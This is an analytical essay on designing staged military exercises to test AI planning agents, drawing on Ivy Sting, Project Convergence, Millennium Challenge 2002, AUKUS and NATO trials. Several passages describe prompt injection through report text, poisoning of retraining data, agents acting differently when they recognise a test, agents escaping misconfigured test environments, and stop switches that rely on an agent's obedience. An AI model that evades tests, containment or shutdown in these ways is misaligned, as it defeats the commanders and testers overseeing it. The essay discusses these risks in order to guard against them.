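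In September 2025, an observer on a hill used the system to send one mission to one gun, which fired one round. At the second event, the division had three guns, a drone and six command nodes, according to the transcript in the U.S. Army's *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025). It ran four "threads", or chains of related tasks such as resupply. *Two divisions team up to transform the Army* (Bailey, 2026) reports that the division was running 35 threads by the fifth event, in March 2026. In May, in a larger exercise called Ivy Mass, the division faced a live opposing force in the field while a separate team attacked its networks. Starting small made faults easier to find, because if one gun doesn't receive its order, engineers have only a few connections to check.

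Joint events show whether different services' systems can exchange data and interpret it correctly. At the fourth Ivy Sting, an Army howitzer used Marine Corps data to fire at a target the Marine Corps had supplied. According to Breaking Defense (2026), this has historically been very hard, though it sounds easy. The hypothetical refuelling agent would face the same problem if one service recorded jet fuel in gallons and another in pounds. A gallon weighs between six and seven pounds, so an agent that confused the units could produce a plan that looked sound but left aircraft without fuel.

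Australian and British forces also joined the series at the fourth event. Allies add further technical problems, and they also decide what data the agent may use. A partner might refuse to let an American agent read its fuel stocks, or might release the figures a day late. Planners should reserve coalition events for testing these problems, and check much earlier that the agent can calculate fuel needs correctly.

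### The gate between stages

A gate is a decision, based on written evidence, about whether an agent moves on, repeats a stage or goes back. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Experimentation for Force Development Handbook* (2021) describes the main purpose of experimentation as producing timely evidence for decisions. Planners should probably not hold an event if they can't name the decision it will inform.

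The invented headquarters sets these gates for its refuelling agent:

| To enter | The team must show | What sends the agent back |
|---|---|---|
| Computer simulation | A written hypothesis, an authority table and permission to use the databases | Nobody can name the step in the procedure that the agent would change |
| Simulated headquarters | Executable plans in at least 475 of 500 simulated base losses | Any action the authority table forbids |
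| Live single-service event | A pass on all four criteria signed before the trial | A missed criterion on quality, errors or authority |
| Live joint event | A week of use on one service's network, including a day of jamming | Staff who can't tell when the agent's data is out of date |
| Coalition event | Correct use of several services' data, and a list of what each ally will share | Any disclosure of data to an ally without clearance |

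Three people decide at each gate whether the agent advances: the J-3 director, who will have to work with it; the head of the test team, who has no connection with its developer; and the network security officer, who must let it onto the system. Any of them can refuse. The developer presents evidence but has no vote. If a result is inconclusive, the agent repeats the stage with more attempts. An agent with a bad database connection goes back to the simulation, but if officers misread the display, the team can change it and repeat the headquarters trial.

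Gates are less tidy in practice. For Capstone 6, the head of the Army's Futures and Concepts Command approved a list of gaps in what the Army can do, and a board of three-star officers chose technologies to fill them. *Project Convergence-Capstone 6* (Borgeson, 2026) quotes an official whose first question about any new sensor is "does it talk to NGC2?" Compatibility is a sensible condition for entry, but a useless sensor could meet it. The command also draws on more than 200 smaller experiments a year, which can in principle sort good technologies from bad before the large event.

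Security was another gate. In a September 2025 memo, the Army's chief technology officer called the early NGC2 prototype "very high risk". Stone, reporting for Reuters, quotes the memo's complaint that the Army couldn't control who saw what or verify that the software was secure. Army officials replied that they had fixed the problems at once and that the first Ivy Sting went ahead without delay, according to dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology news site. A gate should work this way, with a specific fault identified and repaired before the next event, although outsiders have only the Army's word that the repair was made.

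The gate at the end of Capstone 6 is harder to assess. The Army declared NGC2 "ready to scale" on 29 July, the day the event finished (U.S. Army, *Army leaders*, 2026), when analysts could hardly have worked through ten days of data. DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* (2026) reports that a month earlier the Army had chosen the defence company Anduril to lead the system's shared data layer, under a contract worth up to $20 billion over ten years. In the Army's defence, soldiers had already used the data layer for months at Ivy Sting and Ivy Mass, and Capstone 6 could still influence the choice of radios, computers and applications. But the timing makes it doubtful that any result from Capstone 6 could have led the Army to send the data layer back for more work.

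### Freezing the software or changing it daily

Planners must also decide whether developers may alter the software during an event. Ivy Sting encouraged such changes, with soldiers reporting faults and developers working on them overnight. Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, who commands the 4th Infantry Division, told Bailey that companies were "fixing the code in almost real time". The Army set up a laboratory at the division's base where engineers worked with buyers and doctrine writers, according to Breaking Defense's *Here's how the Army is scaling its Next Gen C2 platform* (2025). This is a good way to build a product, because an engineer who sees an officer struggle with a screen can change it before the next morning.

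However, changing the software daily weakens the evidence, because each day's results describe a version that is replaced that night. The invented trial has 72 attempts with the agent over six days. Suppose the agent's plans are executable 80% of the time and the attempts are independent. The estimate from all 72 then has a standard error (its typical distance from the true rate) of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 72), or about 5 percentage points. With a new version every night, there are only 12 attempts per version, and the standard error rises to about 12 points. Practice during the week would also make the versions harder to compare, as it did in Kass's sensor example.

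Developers can also fit the software to the test without meaning to deceive anyone. Before the second Ivy Sting, the division spent a week training its recognition software on the wrecked vehicles that its gunners use as targets. The software then identified one as a tank, which led to a fire mission. The event showed that information could travel from the drone to the gun, but much less about whether the software can recognise tanks, because it had already trained on those wrecks.

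Freezing the software also has drawbacks. A small fault on the first morning, left unrepaired, can spoil a week that took a year to arrange. Commercial models also change so quickly that a report may describe a version nobody still uses. A reasonable compromise is to let developers change the software freely in early events, which are meant to improve it, and to freeze it for any event whose results count toward a gate. If developers must make a repair during a frozen event, the staff can work through an earlier problem again afterwards, and analysts can report the two versions separately. Every log entry should carry a version number so that analysts can tell later which version the officers were using.

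### Project Convergence, from 2020 to Capstone 6

Project Convergence began in 2020 as an Army event at Yuma Proving Ground, Arizona, where soldiers used AI software to help pass targets from sensors to guns. The other US services joined on a large scale in 2021, and British and Australian forces took part in 2022. Capstone 5, in March 2025, had more than 6,000 participants, according to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Army advances battlefield innovation at Project Convergence Capstone 5*. An armoured battalion and a higher headquarters tried NGC2 there without any jamming.

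Sixteen months later, Capstone 6 tested NGC2 with a whole division. It involved 9,700 soldiers, compared with about 4,000 in a normal training rotation at Fort Irwin, according to Breaking Defense's *Project Convergence to stress-test next-gen comms gear in sweltering Mojave Desert* (2026). The opposing force was also stronger, because Fort Irwin has a resident regiment that plays the role every month, whereas at Ivy Mass one of the division's own battalions had played it. Canadian, Australian, British and New Zealand troops formed a brigade with an American battalion for the series' first live multinational manoeuvre.

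Col. Shaun Conlin, who coordinated the units involved, allowed more free play because earlier experiments, he told Borgeson, were "strictly controlled" and couldn't always show whether a system would withstand the strain of combat. GUIDEx supports running controlled events first and a more realistic one later, provided the early events measured the effect that the later one is supposed to confirm.

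Even a live event of this size needed simulation. *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* (Borgeson, 2026) reports that more than 100 staff ran computer-generated forces, including neighbouring divisions, and used the messages from those forces to load the network. The team still hopes to add a better model of effects such as jamming before the next experiment. More than 100 assessors collected data on the ground, roughly one for each of the event's 90-plus technologies, which seems low for ten days of operations across a desert.

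COA-GPT was among the technologies at Capstone 6. By then, the Army Research Laboratory was using it as a testbed for studying how soldiers and AI plan together. Leaders could show the software what they wanted by drawing on a shared map, and researchers could swap its components without rebuilding it. DVIDS, the US military's media service, describes the aim as cutting planning from days or hours to seconds, but gives no results from the exercise. The laboratory next wants to study the human side of planning, including which skills planners will need and how their responsibilities will change. Nothing published from Fort Irwin shows that COA-GPT's plans were better or faster than a staff's own, or that the program had overcome the weaknesses of the 2024 simulation.

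DefenseScoop's reporter spent four days at Capstone 6 and found that soldiers liked the live location tracking and some of the AI applications. They also described overheated equipment, missing data and unreliable connections. Some cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. A test in a simulated headquarters would not have revealed the heat problem, but it could have exposed the missing data much more cheaply.

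### When a series becomes a string of demonstrations

A long series of exercises can produce little knowledge if each event only shows off what is new. A different set of products every year is a warning sign, because no product faces the same test twice. NGC2 avoids this problem because it went from a battalion at Capstone 5, through Ivy Sting, to a division at Capstone 6. It would help to know how many of the other technologies at Fort Irwin had appeared the year before and what had changed since.

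REPMUS, the annual trials of uncrewed systems that the Portuguese Navy hosts off the coast south of Lisbon, brings many systems back to the same waters, whereas Ivy Sting follows one system as it grows. It developed from trials that the navy began with the University of Porto in 2010. Navies, companies and universities bring boats, aircraft and underwater vehicles, and much of the work is making one country's control systems operate with another's machines. Since 2022, NATO has followed REPMUS with Dynamic Messenger, an exercise in which naval forces practise using such systems in operations, so engineers can make changes at REPMUS and sailors can try the result at Dynamic Messenger. REPMUS's organisers could time the same task every year, such as handing control of a boat from one navy to another, but a faster time would mean little if the boats and crews were all different.

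The second sign is the lack of any repeated measure, and the public record of Ivy Sting is weak on this point. In the autumn of 2025, Ellis expected 12 or 13 threads by the fifth event, and Bailey later counted 35. Either the series grew much faster than planned or the Army changed what it counted as a thread. In either case, the count doesn't measure whether soldiers completed any thread faster or with fewer mistakes. *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* (Bailey and Walker, 2026) says one goal of Ivy Mass was to shorten the average time from detection to decision. The Army could have measured this at every event, but the article gives no figures.

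The third sign is a series in which nothing ever fails. Army leaders admitted to failures at Capstone 6, and Gen. Christopher LaNeve promised to walk away from anything that didn't perform as advertised. But officials didn't name any system they would drop. The Army may well keep a full list, and it has reasons not to publish one, since a list of weaknesses would interest an enemy. But without one, outsiders can't tell whether failing at one stage ever keeps a system from moving to the next.

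The planners of the invented refuelling series guard against all three problems by including the loss of an air base at every stage. They time the staff the same way throughout, and record each failure with the software version, the repair and the result of the next attempt. As in the headquarters trial, they vary the details and hide them from the developer, so that an agent can't do well at the third event just because it has seen the answer.

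## Making the exercise realistic: scenario, enemy and freedom to fail

An agent can pass every gate in a series of exercises and still fail its headquarters in war if the exercises gave it tidy data and an enemy that never really tried to beat it. Realism takes time and reduces planners' control over the exercise, so they can't make everything realistic. They have to decide which difficulties the agent most needs to face, and then keep anyone from removing them when play goes badly.

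### Scripted play, free play and mixtures

In scripted play, exercise control decides the events, and often their results, in advance. In free play, both sides choose their own actions, and a simulation or an umpire determines the results.

A script makes comparison easier because every team gets the same problem. But if the script also fixes the results, the exercise can't show whether the agent's plans are any good. For example, if the invented refuelling agent moves the tankers away from a base it rates as vulnerable, and the script destroys ten tankers there anyway, the team gets no credit for the foresight. Likewise, an agent that crowds every tanker onto one base isn't penalised if the script contains no second attack.

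In free play, plans have consequences because the enemy can respond to them. An opposing commander who notices that the agent always sends tankers to the nearest surviving base will attack that base next, and the staff will discover a habit that a scripted exercise would not have revealed. But with free play, analysts need many more runs to separate the agent's effect from luck.

A US Navy example shows how free play can expose faults in doctrine. Adm. Scott Swift, who then led the Pacific Fleet, began a series of "Fleet Problems" in which a specialised opposing team fought his commanders at sea. Filipoff reports in *The Navy's New Fleet Problem Experiments and Stunning Revelations of Military Failure* that Swift found the fleet had never carried out together at sea a critical tactic that it routinely assumed in exercises. Swift also found that some by-the-book procedures could endanger a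 group of ships because they didn't account for a war against a modern navy. Units had passed their certification events without anyone noticing these problems. This is one admiral's account, and it doesn't count how many procedures failed, but these are the kind of faults a planner would hope to find.

A free-play exercise also needs to include enough of the staff work and data systems that the agent is built to handle. In *On Free-Form Gaming*, a note for the research organisation RAND, Jones (1985) warned that free-form games can't adequately represent the many staff and systems operations of a real crisis. An agent that reads fuel databases would have little to do in such a game.

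Most exercises mix scripted and free play. Controllers might script the opening attack and leave the rest to the players, or script only the days when live troops are involved. The invented headquarters instead has an opposing commander play freely against a few practice teams before its trial. The planners then write his most damaging attacks into the 24 problems, so all six teams face the same clever enemy. Since a recorded enemy can't respond to a new plan, the commander returns to play freely at the live stage.

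### Data as messy as the real thing

Exercises usually simplify the information that reaches a staff. If a controller writes that a fuel store has burned down, an officer who has worked on an air base knows that some of the pipes may have survived, that the report may be old, and that someone should phone to check. People fill such gaps from experience. An agent may fill them wrongly or plan as if they didn't exist, but these errors can only appear if the exercise includes such gaps.

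These are some of the difficulties that the planners of the invented trial want in their data:

| What reaches the headquarters | What an experienced officer might do | What the agent might do |
|---|---|---|
| Two reports give different fuel figures for one base | Telephone the base | Use one figure without mentioning the other |
| The latest runway report is six hours old | Treat it as doubtful | Treat it as current |
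| The link to a base fails | Plan on the last figure, with a margin | Read the missing entry as zero and drop the base |
| The key fact is in the remarks at the end of a message | Read to the end | Extract the numbered fields and skip the remarks |

The best source of message traffic for the exercise is probably a recording from an earlier exercise or operation, in the original message formats, with the duplicates, abbreviations and delays left in. Engineers will want to clean it up so that the agent can read it, but then the exercise won't test whether the agent can handle raw traffic, as it would have to in war.

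Planners can also measure how much messy data harms an agent's performance by running each simulated problem once with clean data and once with the original. If an agent produced executable plans in 95 of 100 clean problems and 70 of 100 messy ones, the headquarters would do better to repair its reporting before buying more software. Messy data is also useful because an agent may behave differently if it recognises a test, and suspiciously perfect records could reveal one.

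### What white carding removes

Some white carding, where a controller announces an event instead of staging it, is unavoidable. Controllers will not burn a real fuel store, for example, and in the US Air Force's DASH 3 they white-carded the weather. An announcement makes the exercise a little less realistic for a human staff, but for an agent it can remove the step that the exercise was supposed to test.

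If the controller announces the loss of the burned fuel store aloud, the officers know about it but the database still shows full tanks, so the agent plans with fuel that no longer exists. That error is due more to how the exercise is run than to the agent. If the controller instead types the loss into the database, the agent learns of it immediately and with certainty. In war, somebody would have to infer it from a satellite picture, a call on a bad telephone line and a missing report. A better method is to send the raw evidence through the channels that would carry it in war, and let the staff and the agent work out what happened.

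White-carding a result does more damage than white-carding an event. If a controller rules that the tankers arrived on time, nobody learns whether the plan would have got them there. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) describes an extreme case from an American exercise called Unified Vision 2001. Controllers told the opposing commander, retired Marine lieutenant general Paul Van Riper, that US forces had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although the US commander never knew where they were. The controllers had assumed that future sensors would find them. The command running the exercise then reported to Congress that the exercise had corroborated the new ideas about warfare under study. Van Riper complained and was promised free play the following year.

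### Millennium Challenge 2002

The following year's event, Millennium Challenge 2002, ran from 24 July to 15 August. Congress had ordered it, and it cost $250 million. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* describes the exercise's purpose as assessing whether a joint task force could carry out "rapid decisive operations", a concept for winning quickly with better information. More than 13,500 people took part at 25 locations, some with real ships and aircraft and others in a simulation built from 42 models.

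The scenario was set in 2007. Army Lt. Gen. B. B. Bell led the American side, Blue, with a staff of 350. Van Riper led Red, a force of 90, as a rogue commander in the Persian Gulf. Bell's staff had a new aid called operational net assessment, which combined intelligence about the enemy with predictions of how the enemy would respond to each Blue action. It served much the same purpose as the headquarters agents now under test, though it wasn't an AI agent.

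Blue sent Red an eight-point ultimatum that expired on 27 July. Van Riper concluded that an attack was coming and decided to strike first. He had kept his plans off the radio, using couriers for sensitive messages and lights to tell aircraft to take off. Once the fleet was in range, Red fired missiles from land, from merchant ships and from low-flying aircraft, while speedboats full of explosives rammed Blue's ships. According to Zenko, 19 ships sank, including the aircraft carrier, and Van Riper thought it took ten minutes at most. Bell later admitted that Red had "sunk my damn navy".

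Gen. Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, told the white cell to refloat the ships because he had paratroopers and marines waiting for a live landing. The fullest account of what followed is Van Riper's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which he finished before the exercise ended. By his account, control's final ruling was that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Controllers had worked backwards from the number of ships Blue needed to continue.

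From 29 July, the exercise director gave orders to Van Riper's chief of staff instead of to him. Controllers made Red's air-defence batteries switch on their radars so that Blue could find and bomb them, and planned to turn off any surviving batteries in the simulation. They forbade Red to fire on the aircraft bringing in troops. They refused requests to use chemical weapons from Van Riper and, a few days later, from his chief of staff. When Blue couldn't muster enough force to take four islands, controllers had the defenders of two of them surrender. Blue's sensors failed to find the Red commander, so controllers supplied his location every day until his scheduled death on 9 August. Van Riper had stepped down as commander after six days and stayed on as an adviser.

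Bell praised a planned special forces raid as evidence that operational net assessment worked. Van Riper found that the information behind the raid had come directly from a team in exercise control, and that controllers later worked backwards to connect it to the assessment's database. An AI agent in a headquarters could get undeserved credit in the same way. If a controller gives a hint to a stuck team and the agent then drafts a good plan, the log will show the plan but not the hint.

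### The organisers' defence

Kernan answered his critics at a September press conference, transcribed in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He argued that the event was an experiment and that Van Riper had judged it as an exercise. The transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours. In a real war, Blue would have waited for the chemicals to clear or landed at another site, but it could do neither on American training grounds with troops due elsewhere.

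He also thought the sinking of the fleet was partly an artefact of the exercise's setup. Live ships had to stay in approved sea lanes close to the coast, and the simulation moved their virtual counterparts to match. This put a fleet that would normally fight from over the horizon within sight of Red's shore. The organisers had also switched off the ships' modelled self-defences, which had been firing at civilian traffic.

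This is a good defence of the restart, because the attack doesn't prove that a carrier group would be destroyed in ten minutes, and sending 13,500 people home in the first week would have wasted most of the money. It is a weaker defence of what happened after the restart, since a shortage of transport aircraft doesn't explain why the islands' defenders had to surrender. Kernan insisted that the organisers "did not preconceive anything", but according to Zenko the command's own 752-page final report acknowledged that they constrained Red until "the end state was scripted". Before the exercise Kernan had promised free play and said that Red could win. At the press conference he said he wished he hadn't used the term "free play".

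The two sides also disagreed about what the exercise had validated. Zenko writes that officials claimed success for all 11 major concepts. Kernan was more cautious, and took only two of the four main concepts forward for approval. He held back operational net assessment because the tools for it didn't exist yet. Van Riper thought the event could honestly be presented only as training that may have helped develop some procedures. His objection seems right for any result that depended on a fight after 29 July. For example, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expeditionary Test* quotes the air commander's claim that stealth aircraft had been able to "kick down the door" of Red's air defences. If he meant strikes after that date, controllers had helped the aircraft get past those defences. The objection is weaker for a communications system that let commanders plan together while flying, because whether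 it worked didn't depend on what Red was doing.

The most useful finding about the decision aid came from the unscripted part of the exercise. Maj. Gen. Dean Cash, who ran the experiment for Kernan, said operational net assessment had "obviously" failed, because the staff using it didn't see the attack coming. Bell, who spent hours talking with his subordinate commanders over the network, did sense that something was wrong. Cash had no measurements to support this, and Bell's suspicion didn't save his ships. But it was a specific and unwelcome result about staff who relied on a tool, and a scripted opening would have hidden it.

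### An enemy who attacks the AI

Van Riper beat Blue's sensors by studying what they could detect. An enemy facing an AI agent would do the same, and an exercise in which nobody attacks the agent tests it only against problems that arise by chance. The opposing force can attack an agent in three broad ways. Jamming cuts it off from data or from its users. False signals, such as decoys or fake positions, give it a wrong picture through sensors that are working normally. Corrupted data changes the records it reads or learns from. Text inside a report can also mislead a language model if the model treats it as an instruction.

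In a simulated headquarters, controllers can imitate all of these without touching a real network, by delaying messages, adding false tracks and altering copies of a database. They should first write down what the enemy could plausibly know and reach. If the opposing force can rewrite any record, it will always win and the staff will learn little. Observers then time how long the staff take to notice the interference, and record whether the agent gave any warning and whether the staff could continue without it.

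The invented opposing commander is allowed two hours of jamming, one false report and one altered fuel record a day. He soon finds that he does the most harm by combining them. He alters the fuel figure for one base and then jams its telephone line, so that nobody can call to check the figure.

AUKUS, the defence partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States, has tested AI under deliberate attack. In the TORVICE trial, Australian scientists used electronic warfare, lasers and interference with positioning and timing signals against British and American robotic ground vehicles. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS trials artificial intelligence in robotic vehicles* (2024) explains that the unarmed vehicles stood in for missile launchers, among other roles, and had to finish their missions and stay connected to the network. The UK government says they also scouted routes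 under attack. To judge the vehicles' resilience, an outsider would need to know how many missions they completed under attack and how many undisturbed.

In two other AUKUS trials, the partners changed the AI during the trials. At Upavon, England, in April 2023, they retrained models in flight and exchanged models, according to Shephard Media's *UK plays host to inaugural AUKUS Pillar 2 AI and autonomy trial*. At Project Convergence Capstone 4 in 2024, drones from all three countries shared airspace. The UK government reported that a combined team retrained the AI and loaded it onto the drones, and that the three nations' systems passed data and control to one another. The Australian Department of Defence (2024) saw it as a benefit that the partners were no longer training their systems only on American operations.

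Quick retraining is a sensible answer to an enemy who changes his decoys every day. But if he knows that the team retrains the agent on each day's data, he can plant false examples in that data. A trial of retraining should therefore include some false examples, and the team should run each new version on the previous day's problems to check that it hasn't got worse at them.

It isn't clear from public sources whether the AI from the trials had reached ordinary units by 2026. AUKUS ministers announced in December 2023 that they would bring these technologies into national programmes during 2024. In January 2025, two companies received 12-month contracts, together worth more than A$8 million, but under a separate scheme, the Advanced Strategic Capabilities Accelerator's *AUKUS Electronic Warfare Innovation Challenge*. The July 2025 test flight in the Australian Department of Defence's *Capability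 achievements* was of hypersonic technology.

### When software writes the story and plays the enemy

Exercises need many skilled people to play a thinking enemy and supply a steady flow of believable reports, and NATO is trying to do some of this work with AI. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *AI in Audacious Training* (2026) describes a project involving its Joint Warfare Centre in Norway, which runs exercises for NATO headquarters. One tool, built on NATO's version of Maven, drafts the storyline and the list of events, which planners then edit. Another proposes enemy responses during play, so the people playing the enemy can keep pace with the headquarters. At exercise Loyal Leda 2026, a small team from a second training centre gave an AI agent the exercise's reference documents and had it help generate events during the unscripted phase.

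NATO plans to compare the new methods with the old. Possible measures include the time needed to build an event list, the delay before the enemy responds and the workload of exercise control. These are reasonable but cover only speed and effort. Planners and experts will judge quality by reviewing whether the events are relevant and the enemy credible. A useful addition would be to count how often an enemy move forced the headquarters to change its plan, with separate totals for moves proposed by people and by software.

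The speed could make exercises better as well as cheaper. A controller with a hundred plausible reports to send needn't resort to white carding, and an enemy who responds within ten minutes is harder to fight than one who responds hours later. The risk is that related models end up writing the scenario, playing the enemy and advising the staff. NATO is introducing Maven in both its operational headquarters and its training centres, so planners should check whether the agents on both sides could run on the same language model. Eliahu Niewood, the US Air Force's head of studies and analysis, told a Washington audience in November that the service intends to give both sides the same tools for exploring courses of action. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) also reports his caution that adversaries may think differently.

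Suppose an enemy has 100 possible tricks. The software playing the enemy can generate 70 of them, and the agent advising the staff is prepared for 70. If the two lists are unrelated, the agent will on average be unprepared for 30% of the tricks it meets, or 21 of them. If both programs come from the same model and miss the same 30 tricks, the agent is prepared for every trick it meets and gets a perfect score, although a real enemy could still use those 30. Related models probably overlap less than this, and nobody seems to have measured how much they overlap in a military exercise.

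The planners of the invented trial check for the problem in their computer simulation, where the agent needs 475 executable plans out of 500 to advance. People write half of the problems, and a model from the same family as the agent writes the rest. The agent succeeds in 240 of the related model's 250 problems (96%) but only 215 of the 250 written by people (86%). Its total is 455, so it goes back for more work. If the related model had written all 500 problems, a 96% success rate would have given the agent 480 executable plans, enough to advance. The gap might only mean that people write harder problems, so the planners also run an unrelated model on both sets. If that model does equally well on both, shared blind spots become the likelier explanation.

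Until someone has better evidence, planners could let software write the routine traffic, such as weather reports and fuel returns from undamaged bases. A person should choose the enemy's main moves in any event that counts towards a gate. If that person wants AI help, it should come from a different developer's model.

### Rules that let the enemy win

An idea that does badly in a joint experiment can still teach its backers something. The Defense Science Board's *Phase I Report of the DSB Task Force on Joint Experimentation* (2003), an outside review that covered Millennium Challenge, concluded that an experiment fails only if nobody learns anything from it. Cash similarly told reporters that he wanted his concepts to fail so that he could find out why. But the willingness to let concepts fail doesn't last when the schedule has paratroopers waiting for a beach to be clear.

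The simplest remedy is to keep live troops out of the free-play phase. Kernan himself said he would rather test concepts in simulation, where an experimenter can stop, reset and try again. The invented headquarters plays each campaign to its end in simulation, records who won, and only then resets it for the live flying. Its planners also agree the following rules with the opposing commander:

- Before play, control gives him a written list of everything he may not do, with the reason for each item. Kernan complained both that Van Riper didn't know about some of the constraints and that he knew exactly when Blue had to act. A shared list would have settled which it was.
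- If Blue loses, the loss goes into the results before anyone resets the simulation.
- Controllers may still intervene, but they log the time, the reason and the measures affected. Analysts report those measures with and without the affected attempts.
- The umpires who judge a plan don't know whether the team that wrote it had the agent.

The opposing commander also writes his own report, and the headquarters circulates it unedited with the official one. Van Riper gave six copies of his report to senior officers. A researcher at the National Security Archive (2024) requested its release in 2013, and the Pentagon declassified part of it eleven years later, after a review by five agencies.

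## Setting what agents may do during play, and keeping the exercise safe

A clever enemy and messy data make an agent's behaviour harder to predict, so planners also have to limit the damage it can do. One way is to control how directly its output leads to action. The authority table sets the outer limits of what the agent may do, but planners can start play well inside them and loosen control as the evidence improves.

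### Four ways to place an agent beside a staff

**In shadow mode, the agent runs on live exercise data and testers record its output, but nobody acts on it.** Testers learn whether the agent keeps up with the message traffic, whether its plans are executable and whether it attempts anything the authority table forbids. The staff lose nothing if the agent fails, so testers can try it during somebody else's training exercise. But shadow mode can't show how people come to rely on the agent, because the staff never see its plans.

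It also hides the consequences of those plans. Suppose the invented refuelling agent would move every tanker to a distant base at seven o'clock, but the staff leave them where they are. At eight, the database still shows the tankers at the old base, and the agent plans from there. It never has to deal with the results of its earlier decision, so each plan could look sensible even if following them all would have left the campaign out of fuel by evening.

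**When the agent gives advice on request, officers ask it for a plan or an answer and take any action themselves.** Soldiers at African Lion used the language model in Maven roughly this way. Observers can see when officers consult the agent, whether they check its answers and what they change. However, because the officers choose the questions, the agent will look better than it is if they consult it only on easy problems, and worse if they consult it only when they are stuck. Testers can reduce this distortion by telling teams to consult it on randomly chosen problems.

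**With action after approval, the agent prepares an action and waits for a named officer to accept it.** Testers can measure how long approval takes, which proposals officers reject and whether the agent asks permission when it should. A careful officer corrects a bad plan before it does any harm, which makes the agent harder to judge by itself, so testers should keep its first draft as well as the approved version. Approval can also come very late. CBS News reported that in the three-minute drill at African Lion, a person approved the target at the end of the chain and ordered an artillery unit to strike. An observer couldn't tell from the approval alone whether that person would have picked the same target from the raw data.

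**Under "action unless vetoed", the agent announces what it will do and goes ahead after a set time if nobody objects.** This arrangement shows whether people can supervise the agent at its own speed. Its weakness is that an officer's silence may not mean agreement. The officer may be on the telephone or may not have seen the notice, so the system should log whether anyone opened it.

A veto also reverses the rule in the invented authority table that the agent treats silence as a refusal. The planners would have to change that rule one action at a time. They could reasonably start with queries to an air base, since an unnecessary query wastes only a few minutes. Moving a flight below the priority the commander gave it would be a poor choice, because the flight may miss its tanker before anyone notices.

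### When to move to the next placement

The invented headquarters sets these conditions:

| To move to | The headquarters requires |
|---|---|
| Advice on request | Executable plans for at least 19 of 20 base losses in shadow mode, and no attempt at a forbidden action |
| Action after approval | Teams that find at least eight of ten errors planted in the agent's advice |
| Action unless vetoed | The same success rate under heavy message traffic, a rehearsed stop, and an action that staff can reverse before it does harm |

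The headquarters applies the conditions to each kind of action separately, because an agent that schedules tankers well may still misread a runway report. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) argues that commanders should qualify agents on their records at particular tasks. It cites results from the evaluation organisation METR, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts. The same model failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Nichols's own experience comes from commanding dozens of agents in his basement as a hobby, which is very different from working in a joint headquarters, but the uneven METR results show a real problem with promoting an agent on its average score.

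A new version of the software goes back to shadow mode, at least for a day.

### Stopping the agent and working without it

Anyone in the invented exercise, including the officers who use the agent, the observers and the controllers, can stop it without giving a reason. Only the head of the test team can restart it, and only after finding out what went wrong.

The stop works from outside the agent, by cutting its access to data and other systems. A typed instruction to stop would work only if the agent obeyed it. Davidovic includes self-halting among the forms of initiative that agents built on language models can show. This is useful, but the headquarters also needs a switch that works when the agent does not halt itself.

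Planners should rehearse stopping the agent before play begins, and again without warning during play. A controller orders the stop while the agent is busy and times how long it takes until the agent's last logged action. In the invented headquarters' first rehearsal, the screen goes blank within three seconds, but the log shows two more database queries in the following minute because the switch closed the display and left the program running. Technicians repair the switch, and the headquarters repeats the rehearsal.

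Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. For example, it may have reserved fuel at a second base but not yet assigned it to a flight. A J-4 officer therefore needs a list of unfinished actions that is kept outside the agent, and has to complete or cancel each one.

The staff then work by hand and need a picture of the situation they can trust. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that maintains this picture from one shift to the next but mixes its own inferences with the original observations, so the officer who takes over can't tell them apart. In the invented headquarters, a clerk prints the fuel figures every hour with the time and source of each, and marks any the agent has estimated. Observers time how long the staff take to produce an executable plan from that sheet. They compare this with the time for teams that never had the agent, since staff who have watched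 software plan all morning may start more slowly.

Someone also has to be able to reconstruct events afterwards. For each problem, the log should hold:

- the software version, the agent's instructions and the contents of its memory at the start
- every message and database entry the agent read, as it stood at that moment
- every tool the agent used and every option it discarded
- each proposal, with the name of the officer who answered it and the time
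- every stop, repair and hint from a controller

The agent should not have permission to alter the log. The log should also include the agent's explanations of its plans, but analysts shouldn't treat these as a record of what the software did, because a language model can write a plausible account that leaves out a crucial step.

### Keeping exercise networks apart from real ones

In 2026, AI agents under evaluation reached real outside systems after testers misconfigured the environments meant to contain them. Richard and colleagues attribute the failures that developers disclosed that July to testing practices that are still largely ad hoc.

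Exercise staff should check the separation by trying to break it, because a network diagram shows only what the engineers intended. Before play, a technician in the invented headquarters logs in with the agent's own account and tries to reach the internet, the real fuel system and an ordinary email server. The technician repeats this after every change to the network, because a connection that somebody opens on Wednesday to repair a database may still be open on Thursday.

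The network and access rights have to keep the agent out of real systems, because telling it to stay inside the exercise isn't enough. If its instructions describe everything around it as simulated, it has no reliable way to recognise a real system when it encounters one.

People may also act on an agent's mistake. Suppose the agent's query about a burned fuel store reaches the real air base, and a duty officer there sends out the fire crew. To prevent this, the invented headquarters gives the agent copies of its databases, an address book of only exercise addresses, and a message template that begins with the word "exercise".

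Live events can't fully separate the exercise network from operational systems, because real aircraft need real orders. An officer can copy each approved plan by hand into the system that directs the aircraft. This takes time and can introduce typing errors, but it gives someone a last chance to notice that a tanker has the wrong destination.

### From simulated dogfights to live flight

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, had to solve a harder version of the safety problem in its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, which put AI agents in control of a fighter. The agents began in simulations, where they won all five dogfights against human opposition. But according to Defense News (2024), they hadn't yet learned to follow safety rules, including those that keep a pilot from breaking the jet. Their wins are therefore weak evidence of how they would have performed under the limits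 of a real cockpit.

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how ACE teams ran an agent first in a software simulation and then in one connected to real hardware before it flew. The aircraft was the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified F-16 at the US Air Force Test Pilot School in California. The agents first flew it in early December 2022, less than three years after the programme's simulated dogfights began, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

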